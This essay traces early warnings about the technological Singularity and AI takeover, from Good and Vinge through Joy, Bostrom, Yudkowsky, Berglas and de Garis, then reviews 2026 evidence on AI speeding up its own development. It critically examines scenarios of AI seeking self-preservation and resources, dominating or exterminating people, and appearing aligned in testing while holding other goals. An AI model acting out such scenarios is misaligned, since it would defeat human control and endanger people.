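# Early warnings about the technological Singularity and the argument for an off-switch

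## The idea of a technological Singularity and the people who debated it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which intelligence greater than any human's begins to drive change that people can neither predict nor control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, began calling it the Singularity in the 1980s and wrote the best-known account of the idea in a 1993 paper. Over the next fifteen years or so, a fairly small circle of programmers, philosophers, inventors and journalists debated it, mostly on mailing lists and personal websites and at a few conferences.

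Most people in that circle looked forward to the event. Many were transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. They hoped that superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, would cure diseases, end poverty and perhaps defeat ageing. A minority accepted the same forecast but concluded that such machines might end human existence. They had to consider whether people could switch off a dangerous machine, and what to do if they could not.

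### Good's intelligence explosion

The reasoning behind the technological Singularity predates the term. Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas on the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), records that in 1951 Alan Turing thought machines, once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, sketched a mechanism for this in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He added that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He gave the full version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opened with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

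Good's argument takes up only a few lines and runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. Good called this runaway an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.
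5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Writers who quote the passage often leave out the condition about docility, as Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI. The condition is strange because Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, so they would have to rely on its docility before they could enforce it.

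Good also answered people who saw no point in building a machine only as clever as a human, such as the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had remarked that there are easier ways to make a human brain. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for about twice the money. This was a guess, and it matters because if it is wrong, machines might reach the human level and stay there for a long time.

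The other weak point is the runaway itself. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but this doesn't guarantee that the improvements would continue or accelerate. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in 1998, when he invited 34 people to examine Vinge's version of the idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He described an engineer that works on making itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves, the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. If the first step takes one year, the second takes 1/1.01 years, the third takes 1/1.01² years, and the infinite series adds up to 101 years.

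If the difficulty also grows by 1% with each step, every step takes a year and growth is steady. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down. Hanson expected the easy gains to come first and pointed to cases where they had. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, factory workers improve more slowly with time, and computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up the improvement of chips. An explosion is still possible, but whether it would "unquestionably" happen, as Good claimed, depends on how fast the problems get harder, which is an open empirical question.

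### Vinge's forecast

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's idea of a runaway in machine intelligence and predicted when it would happen. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, he wrote, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

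Vinge's case for a sharp break rests on speed. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. By analogy, Vinge argued, minds that run those experiments much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans left the animals. He called the moment a singularity because people's existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He thought it might surprise even the researchers who set it off.

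He saw four ways in which it could come about:

- Researchers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks "wake up", together with their users, as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so intimate that one may reasonably count the users as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

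This range matters for the later argument about off-switches. An off-switch is easy to picture on a computer that somebody has built, but much harder to define for a network that includes its own users, and switching off an enhanced person is a different problem again. Most of the warnings that followed were about computers, not networks of users or enhanced people.

Every route except the biological one depended in large part on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Largely because of that trend, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been predicting the same thing for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Good had earlier thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

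Vinge was less sure about the hardware than the dates suggest. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation, most participants thought machines with the raw power of a brain were ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, and that existing hardware might therefore be too weak by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, there might never be a Singularity. Hardware progress would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. He also expected many false starts with the software, so that thinking machines would arrive only once the hardware was well beyond the brain's.

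He did not believe that anyone could stop the Singularity. If it can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined for long.

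Vinge called himself a technological optimist, even though he predicted the Singularity, listed human extinction among its possible results and admitted that he would be more comfortable watching it from a thousand years away than from twenty. He had hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building machines. But in *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, he wrote that enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one with a long evolutionary history of deadly competition.

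Twelve years later, in a talk to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) presented the Singularity as one of four scenarios. The others were a collapse of computing, a levelling-off of hardware, and a world of ubiquitous law enforcement by computer. He still rated the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters". He also distinguished a hard takeoff, which would take days or even hours and which he thought tailor-made for nightmares, from a soft takeoff, which would take years and might leave time to plan.

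### What people meant by the word

Part of the disagreement arose because people used "Singularity" to mean different things. In the 1998 discussion, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims: that technological progress becomes extremely fast, that someone creates superintelligence, and that nobody can predict what comes after the Singularity. He accepted that the first two might well be true but doubted the third. If people could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, he pointed out, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they could not foresee the effects of their actions.

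The same goes for warnings. Anyone who says that superintelligent machines may kill everybody is predicting something beyond Vinge's horizon, so the people who gave this warning could not also hold that the future was completely unpredictable. They needed the weaker claim that people cannot foresee the details.

### Extropians, singularitarians and the Summits

Transhumanism had several branches. The World Transhumanist Association was a broad international membership organization that argued for the ethical use of technology to extend human capacities. The Extropians were an earlier and more exuberant group around the philosopher Max More, and much of the early debate took place on their mailing list. One Extropian, Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, introduced the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. The word soon came to mean a person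 who thinks a Singularity is likely and, with careful guidance, desirable, and who works to bring it about safely.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, set out principles for singularitarians and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. At first he wanted to hasten the Singularity. Within about eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he shifted his focus from building powerful AI to building AI that stays good for people. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was therefore devoted to bringing about something its best-known researcher now considered a mortal danger.

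The institute also gave the two sides a place to meet. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, it founded this conference series in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, and the investor Peter Thiel. The first summit was held at Stanford University on 13 May. The press release, which Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians' list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), announced that Kurzweil would give the keynote, on whether the takeoff would be soft or hard and how humans would stay in control. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Max More asked whether superwisdom would come with superintelligence. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who did not want a Singularity, appeared from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional video image.

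Three days before the event, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (2006) that no speaker seemed likely to call for government regulation of intelligent machines. He wanted a public movement behind such rules, like the ones for the environment and consumer safety. In his account, Yudkowsky saw the dangers clearly but had only contempt for regulation, while McKibben wanted a total ban, which Hibbard thought shameful and politically impossible.

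The second Summit, in San Francisco in September 2007, drew about 600 people. Bailey (2007) reported in the *Reason* magazine article *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that Yudkowsky sorted believers into three schools, which resembled Bostrom's three claims. Accelerationists such as Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of information technology. The Event Horizon school followed Vinge in stressing how little anyone could predict, and the Intelligence Explosion school followed Good.

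The speakers disagreed about nearly everything else. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought machines would help eliminate poverty and might make people morally better, and he expected such machines within ten years. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that self-improving machines would seek to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and so might compete dangerously with people. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating at all, since world output had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. The roboticist Rodney Brooks preferred to think of the Singularity as a period rather than an event. Corwin reported in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that Brooks thought a powerful AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as somebody was to accidentally build a 747 in the back yard.

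### Three kinds of critic

Before the Stanford meeting, Todd Davies, one of its organisers, said that some people see the Singularity as positive and work to hasten it, while others think it unlikely, or dangerous and undesirable. He left out the people who both wanted a Singularity and feared it, even though his partners at the Singularity Institute were among them. Including them, there are three groups of critics.

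**Doubters** thought the Singularity would not happen, or not soon. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that a computer running a program only manipulates symbols and understands nothing, however intelligent its answers look. The physicist Roger Penrose held that human thought involves something no computer can reproduce. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), the science journalist John Horgan judged the brain far too complex to replicate in a computer soon. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected Kurzweil's timetable but shared his values, even saying he would salute witty machines that made humans obsolete.

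Searle's argument weakens the warnings less than it may seem to, because it concerns whether a machine has a mind, and a machine that understands nothing in his sense could still outplan its owners. Doubts about when the Singularity would come, or about runaway growth in machine intelligence, address the danger more directly.

**Opponents** believed that a Singularity, or the machines that would lead to it, was a real possibility, and they wanted people to prevent it. Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, made the most famous argument for this in 2000, when he called on researchers to give up technologies he judged too dangerous. McKibben argued something similar.

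**Worried supporters** wanted a Singularity but feared it could go badly. They included Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hibbard. Hibbard disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to design safe machines and what role government should play, but he too expected great benefits from such machines. The group agreed more with the optimists than with Joy about what the future could offer, but more with Joy about the dangers.

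The warnings came from the opponents and the worried supporters. Vinge shared their fear but, unlike the opponents, did not believe anyone could prevent the Singularity, and Good eventually came to agree with him. In a 1998 biographical note, which his longtime assistant Leslie Pendleton passed on to Barrat, Good recalled his old sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

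### Main texts, 1993 to 2009

- 1993: Vernor Vinge, *The Coming Technological Singularity*
- 2000: Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*
- 2000: Max More, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*
- 2001: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*
- 2002: Nick Bostrom, *Existential Risks*
- 2002: Bill Hibbard, *Super-Intelligent Machines*
- 2003: Nick Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*
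- 2003: Bill McKibben, *Enough*
- 2005: Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, *The Artilect War*
- 2005: Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*
- 2008: Stephen Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*
- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*
- By 2009: Anthony Berglas, a computer scientist, *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*

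## How the critics thought a Singularity could end human existence

The people who feared smarter machines disagreed about how the disaster would happen. Some expected people to starve in an economy that no longer needed them. Others feared runaway copying, a machine with a badly chosen goal, or a war between humans over whether to build such machines at all. These arguments are largely independent, so refuting one would not necessarily refute the others. Several also depend less on a Singularity than one might expect.

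### How Joy came to write his warning

In the autumn of 1998, Bill Joy and the philosopher John Searle were attending Telecosm, a technology conference. They were sitting in a hotel bar when Ray Kurzweil joined them, and he and Searle resumed an argument from a panel. Kurzweil said technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious.

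In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to the day an inventor he respected told him that sentient robots were close. He had always thought of them as science fiction.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that disturbed Joy most described two futures. In one, people hand over so many decisions to machines that they can no longer do without the machines. In the other, people keep control, but a tiny elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. That elite might exterminate the rest of humanity if it were ruthless, or, if it were soft-hearted, keep people fed, busy and psychologically adjusted, like domestic animals. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil named only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's.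 Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

*Wired* published Joy's essay in April 2000. He never uses the word "Singularity", and superhuman intelligence is only part of his case. He writes about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because he thinks they share a danger. His experience in computing added to his worry. He expected that by 2030 manufacturers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, but he had struggled throughout his career to make software reliable, and he thought engineers tend to overestimate their design abilities.

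### Competition

After reading Kurzweil, Joy found a similar argument in *Robot*, a book by Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University. When the Panama isthmus rose and joined the two Americas, Moravec wrote, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought superior robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Even if no robot attacked or disliked people, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would drive up prices until people could not afford the necessities of life.

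Moravec offered this as a forecast, and he expected robots to succeed humans in the end. Joy quoted it as a warning.

The weakest premise is the completely free market, which Moravec gave up in the next paragraph. He pointed out that governments collect taxes and could use them to support people in comfort on the products of robot labour, "perhaps for a long while". He thought the main human job in the twenty-first century would be to keep the robot industries cooperating by passing laws that required them to be nice. So people would die out only if governments lost the power or the will to tax the robots, which would be more a political failure than an economic one.

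The economic argument also has a gap, because people who own land and energy get rich when the prices of those resources soar. The people in danger are those who live on wages and own little. Standard trade theory suggests that even they would find something to sell to more productive robots, but their pay might not cover their food. Owners are safe only as long as the robots respect property law. The comparison with mammals is also loose, since opossums still live in South America and one species has spread as far north as Canada.

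Moravec's argument requires robot industries to outgrow the governments that could tax them. This does not strictly require an intelligence explosion, but it is much easier to imagine if machines improve within months than if they take generations.

### Self-replication

Joy's own argument concerns copying, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines could copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one replicator can become many.
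2. Building nuclear weapons took rare materials and closely protected information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. The new technologies would mainly take knowledge.
3. Companies are developing them for profit, so the knowledge will spread through ordinary commerce.
4. Individuals or small groups could therefore cause destruction that once took a state, by accident or on purpose, and copying could carry it across the planet.

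Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". One of his examples was a disease designed to kill selectively, as in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*. Another came from Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had inspired much of the interest in nanotechnology. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, which people in the field called the "gray goo problem". He had suggested a shield of defensive nanomachines, a sort of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy rejected the idea because the shield might itself attack the biosphere. That left Joy with relinquishment, the deliberate decision not to develop such technologies.

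The doubtful premise is that knowledge is enough, and how doubtful it is depends on the technology. It is most plausible for engineered microbes, because living things already copy themselves. But in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, a paper he was still revising in January 2012, Berglas (2008) thought even biotechnology was over-hyped as a threat, since our bodies are very good at fighting microbes after billions of years of practice. That is not very reassuring, because natural selection favours germs that spread, and a germ that kills all its hosts dies with them. Someone who designs a germ to kill need not care about that, so the history of natural disease is a poor guide to what a designer could do.

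The premise is much weaker for robots. A robot that copies itself needs metals, factories and computer chips, and Berglas points out that making chips takes large investments and big teams of specialists.

Nanomachines are the most speculative case. After talking to physicists, Joy had believed for years that nanotechnology might not work. In 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy then thought it quite likely that the breakthrough to assemblers, machines that build things molecule by molecule, would come within twenty years. More than twenty-six years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

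Joy thought runaway copying inside computers was a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a network. Berglas, by contrast, thought the most dangerous replicator was a program clever enough to copy itself onto other people's computers. Such a program needs no laboratory or factory.

### Selection

In the January 2012 draft, Berglas argues as follows:

1. Once a computer can program about as well as people can, it can set off Good's runaway by improving its own code. It might go from barely intelligent to far beyond people in a very short time.
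2. An AI is software, so it can run on any hardware it gains access to. More hardware makes it more intelligent, which helps it obtain more hardware and push out competitors.
3. If there are many AIs and one of them both wants to dominate the world and is able to, it will. Over time the only AIs left will be the ones that were good at surviving.
4. Such an AI has no use for people, who consume resources and might endanger it.
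5. People will therefore go the way of every other human-like species, all of which are extinct.

He also explains why nobody should expect the AI to be fond of people. Humans love their children and help their neighbours because those instincts helped their ancestors leave descendants. Software that can simply be run on another computer doesn't need a family or a tribe, so it would have no reason to develop the same instincts.

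To support the first step, Berglas estimates how much information separates people from chimpanzees. The human genome would fit on an audio CD, which holds about 700 megabytes. He assumes that 1.5% of it encodes genes, that a tenth of those genes are related to intelligence, and that 1% of the gene-coding DNA differs between the two species. This gives 700 × 1.5% × 10% × 1%, or about 0.01 megabytes. He reasons that if such a small change turned an ape into a human, a few clever insights might suddenly produce AI, and a superhuman machine might not be much harder to build than a human-level one.

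The arithmetic is right, but it measures the length of the recipe rather than the difficulty of finding it. Natural selection took millions of years to find this one. The calculation also leaves out the DNA that controls when genes switch on and off, where many of the important differences may lie.

The third step is weaker still. Berglas's near-tautology that the AI that is good at world domination will be good at world domination is true, but doesn't show that any such AI will exist. Natural selection needs a population that reproduces with variation over many generations, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy, much as farmers decide which cattle to breed.

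Berglas argues that people favour competitive AIs because they are competing with each other. Politicians, companies, research groups and states all want AIs that can beat their rivals. He adds that controlling the world would help with almost any other goal, so an AI might seek control without having inherited any urge to dominate.

The first and third steps are in tension, however. If machine intelligence runs away quickly, the leading AI leaves the others behind before selection has had many generations to work, so its behaviour depends mostly on what its makers built into it. Yudkowsky hoped to use this by building a Friendly AI, one with goals designed to stay good for people, which might come first and prevent unfriendly ones from developing. Berglas called that wishful thinking because he thought the force of evolution was too strong, but selection has little effect when there is only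 one contender, unless the winner later splits into rival copies. If the runaway is slow, selection has more time to work, but people also have more time to interfere.

### Indifference

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky described dangers that did not depend on a struggle for survival. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, because a well-meaning team made a mistake when designing its goals.

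The example is deliberately silly, to separate intelligence from good sense about what is worth doing. Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal, including one that no human would share. If its goal did not include people's welfare, it would have no reason to spare them when they were in the way. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), writing that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

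Yudkowsky also described how a careful team could give a machine the wrong goal. He told a story, probably apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did very well on their pictures but failed on new ones. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a machine might appear to share its builders' goals during testing but turn out to have different ones when its circumstances change.

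A machine clever enough to take over the world would probably understand that nobody wanted that many paperclips, as many people point out in reply to the argument. But it could understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a confidence trickster understands his victims, so this objection is weaker than it seems. The argument shows only that a bad goal is possible, though. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could equally well have a friendly top goal, and that it would then keep it.

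The argument is weaker about timing. If a paperclip machine improves slowly, its owners will notice it behaving oddly while they are still stronger than it is, and they will repair it or go bankrupt. The mistake can be fatal only if it stays hidden or harmless until the machine is too powerful to correct.

Yudkowsky thought this could happen, and he compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each splitting atom causes, on average, fewer than one other atom to split, but it grows by itself if the average is even slightly above one. A machine that improves itself might cross a similar threshold, and no one could tell from decades of slow AI research how fast progress would be afterwards.

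### War

Machines do not have to harm anyone in the scenario of de Garis, in *The Artilect War*. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build an artificial brain, published a book with that title in 2005 and condensed it into a conference paper in 2008. An "artilect" is an artificial intellect, a machine of godlike intelligence. His argument goes like this:

1. Physics allows artilects. The brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, by his estimate, while a handheld device that stored one bit on each atom could perform 10⁴⁰. One the size of an asteroid could reach 10⁵².
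2. Humanity will divide over whether to build them. "Cosmists" will want to, almost as a religion. "Terrans" will oppose them for fear that artilects might exterminate people as pests. "Cyborgs" will want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains.
3. Terrans can win only while artilects do not yet exist, so they will have to strike first.
4. Cosmists can follow this reasoning as well as anyone, and will arm themselves in advance.
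5. The two sides will fight late in the twenty-first century, with weapons that kill billions.

This is the logic of preventive war, and it would apply even if artilects were impossible, as long as enough people believed they were coming. Processing speed matters little for the same reason. De Garis admits that the supercomputers of his day came close to the brain's speed but were still far from intelligent.

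De Garis's argument breaks down where he moves from disagreement to mass killing. Part of his evidence for this step comes from votes he held at the end of his talks on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, which usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. But people who attend a lecture on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity, and voting for one side doesn't show that someone would kill for it. De Garis himself said that most of the voters, like him, were highly ambivalent.

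His other evidence is a graph of deaths in major wars, which rise from one million in the Napoleonic wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. From this he predicts billions of deaths in the next one. A curve through three wars can't support that prediction. The graph leaves out the Taiping civil war in China in the 1850s and 1860s, which historians commonly estimate killed 20 million people or more, as many as he gives for the First World War half a century later. It also leaves out the decades since 1945, in which no war has approached the death toll of the Second World War.

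The idea is older than the book, and some of its early readers saw a less violent ending. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list about an interview with de Garis, Finney (1997) compared him with Moravec. In both men's futures, the builders could go into space and leave Earth to the Terrans, which Moravec had suggested would keep things stable for a while.

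Parts of the conflict de Garis described have since emerged, but the sides look little like his. In 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models, called for all leading AI companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. Public opposition has mostly been through local politics. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

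### Losing humanity without dying

Joy also feared that humanity could end without anyone dying. Kurzweil hoped that people would gradually replace their bodies and brains with technology and so become nearly immortal. Joy doubted that they would still be human afterward. He thought a robotic existence would not resemble a human one in any sense that we understand, and that the robots would not be our children.

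He took his worry to Danny Hillis, the co-founder of Thinking Machines Corporation, whose judgment on such matters he trusted more than anyone's. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That is comforting, but it is also frightening, because if every step is small and pleasant, people may agree to each one and end up somewhere they would never have chosen to go.

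Bill McKibben made a fuller case in *Enough* (2003). He wrote mostly about genetic engineering of children but extended the argument to robotics and nanotechnology. He argued that people find meaning in effort and limits, and used his own marathon running as an example. A runner whose parents had bought her better muscles could never be sure that the achievement was hers. He also expected competition to make parents feel that they had to buy enhancements for their children, and each engineered child to become outdated when a better version came along.

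The argument assumes both that enhancement would turn people into something no longer human and that this would be a loss. The second assumption is harder to defend. People already change gradually from infants into adults, with different bodies, memories and wishes, and few regard this as a kind of death. McKibben's example of the runner seems to show that enhancement can take something away, but it doesn't show that nothing could replace what is lost.

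Berglas considered an even more extreme version of the optimistic view. If worms evolved into apes and apes into people, he wrote, one might celebrate AI replacing people as the next step. He rejected this because he loved his two small daughters and thought AI would mean their death.

Merging with machines would not necessarily kill anyone, so Joy and McKibben have to show why a change people choose would be a catastrophe. Moravec, Berglas and Yudkowsky, however, write about people who would die against their will.

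### The odds

Joy cited two estimates of the risk of human extinction. The philosopher John Leslie put it at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", adding that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy found neither estimate encouraging, especially since both left out horrible outcomes short of extinction.

The two figures are closer than they sound, because a 30 percent risk of extinction leaves a 70 percent chance of survival, which is also better than even. The pessimist and the optimist could have agreed on the odds but not on whether to be alarmed.

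Leslie's and Kurzweil's figures are both judgments, because nobody can count how many civilizations have built superintelligent machines and how many of those survived. Neither figure isolates the danger from machines. Leslie, for instance, was considering human extinction in general. Joy writes that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. The physicists could calculate this because they knew a good deal about how nuclei and hot gases behave, whereas Leslie and Kurzweil had no comparable theory.

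Leslie thought that anyone who accepted the physicist Brandon Carter's doomsday argument should consider the risk substantially higher. If humanity has a long future and spreads across the galaxy, people alive today are among the very earliest humans who will ever live. Carter thought we should be reluctant to believe that we are so exceptional, and should therefore take a short future more seriously. But Leslie says the argument can only be used to revise an estimate that someone has already made by considering particular dangers.

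### Whether machine intelligence is running away

Joy's replicators, de Garis's war and the loss of humanity through merging could all happen without a runaway increase in machine intelligence, but the other arguments depend on one. Berglas's and Yudkowsky's arguments require machines to improve faster than people can react, Bostrom's requires the paperclip machine to outgrow its owners before they can repair it, and Moravec's requires robots to outgrow governments.

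Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that problems may get harder as fast as the machine gets smarter. Nobody could test this at the time. Now AI companies use their own systems to help build the next ones, so researchers can at least begin to measure the feedback. *Technical primer*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, describes AI systems that write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

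*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts Anthropic's claim in 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code (the code it accepts into its software). Anthropic also reported that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and much of a company's code does nothing to make its next model smarter.

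Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, tried to work out how strong the feedback has to be. They accept that machines may design better machines, but they deny that this makes Good's intelligence explosion inevitable. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in the number of researchers or the computing power people supply. In their model this happens when the following product is greater than one:

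*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms*

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. If the product of the terms is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the acceleration dies out, like the chain reaction in Fermi's pile below its threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms had both been roughly tripling every year. They set the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5, measuring capability on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score. The remaining term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research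 by more than about 15%.

They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later said that a newer model made them four times as productive, and the estimate compounds that fourfold gain over the 16 points.

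That falls short of the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from people judging their own work. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point seems to be rising. The calculation also treats progress as a single number, which hides bottlenecks. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cut the computing power needed for one of them to zero, the total would only halve, and progress would then stall until someone improved the other.

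Some newer evidence points to a stronger effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its researchers estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress at the earlier rate in one year. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and they saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration over the next year.

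The size of the speed-up is less certain than that interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted. He said that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say how much. Salvaggio is more suspicious, and notes that METR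 has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. The economists' estimate isn't fully independent of METR's, because their lead author works at METR.

The Indian Express also reports METR's finding that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier. In the economists' formula, a twelvefold gain reaches 15% a point only if the model scores no more than about 17 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above it, and the internal model is presumably stronger. If it were 20 points above, the average gain would be about 12% a point. So even by these very generous self-reports, the gain appears to be rising but still below the 15% threshold, although the most recent improvements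 may have been worth more than the average.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's AI agents went from completing 23% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours to completing 46%. A single average can mislead, however, because success varied by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the hard tasks stay hard, they could become the sort of bottleneck the economists describe.

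The pace of progress, whether doubled or steady, doesn't show whether progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains why with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It measures how strongly each improvement helps with the next, relative to how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above one, improvements amplify each other. But a system only just above one may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice, while one below it may still improve quickly because its owners keep adding people and computers.

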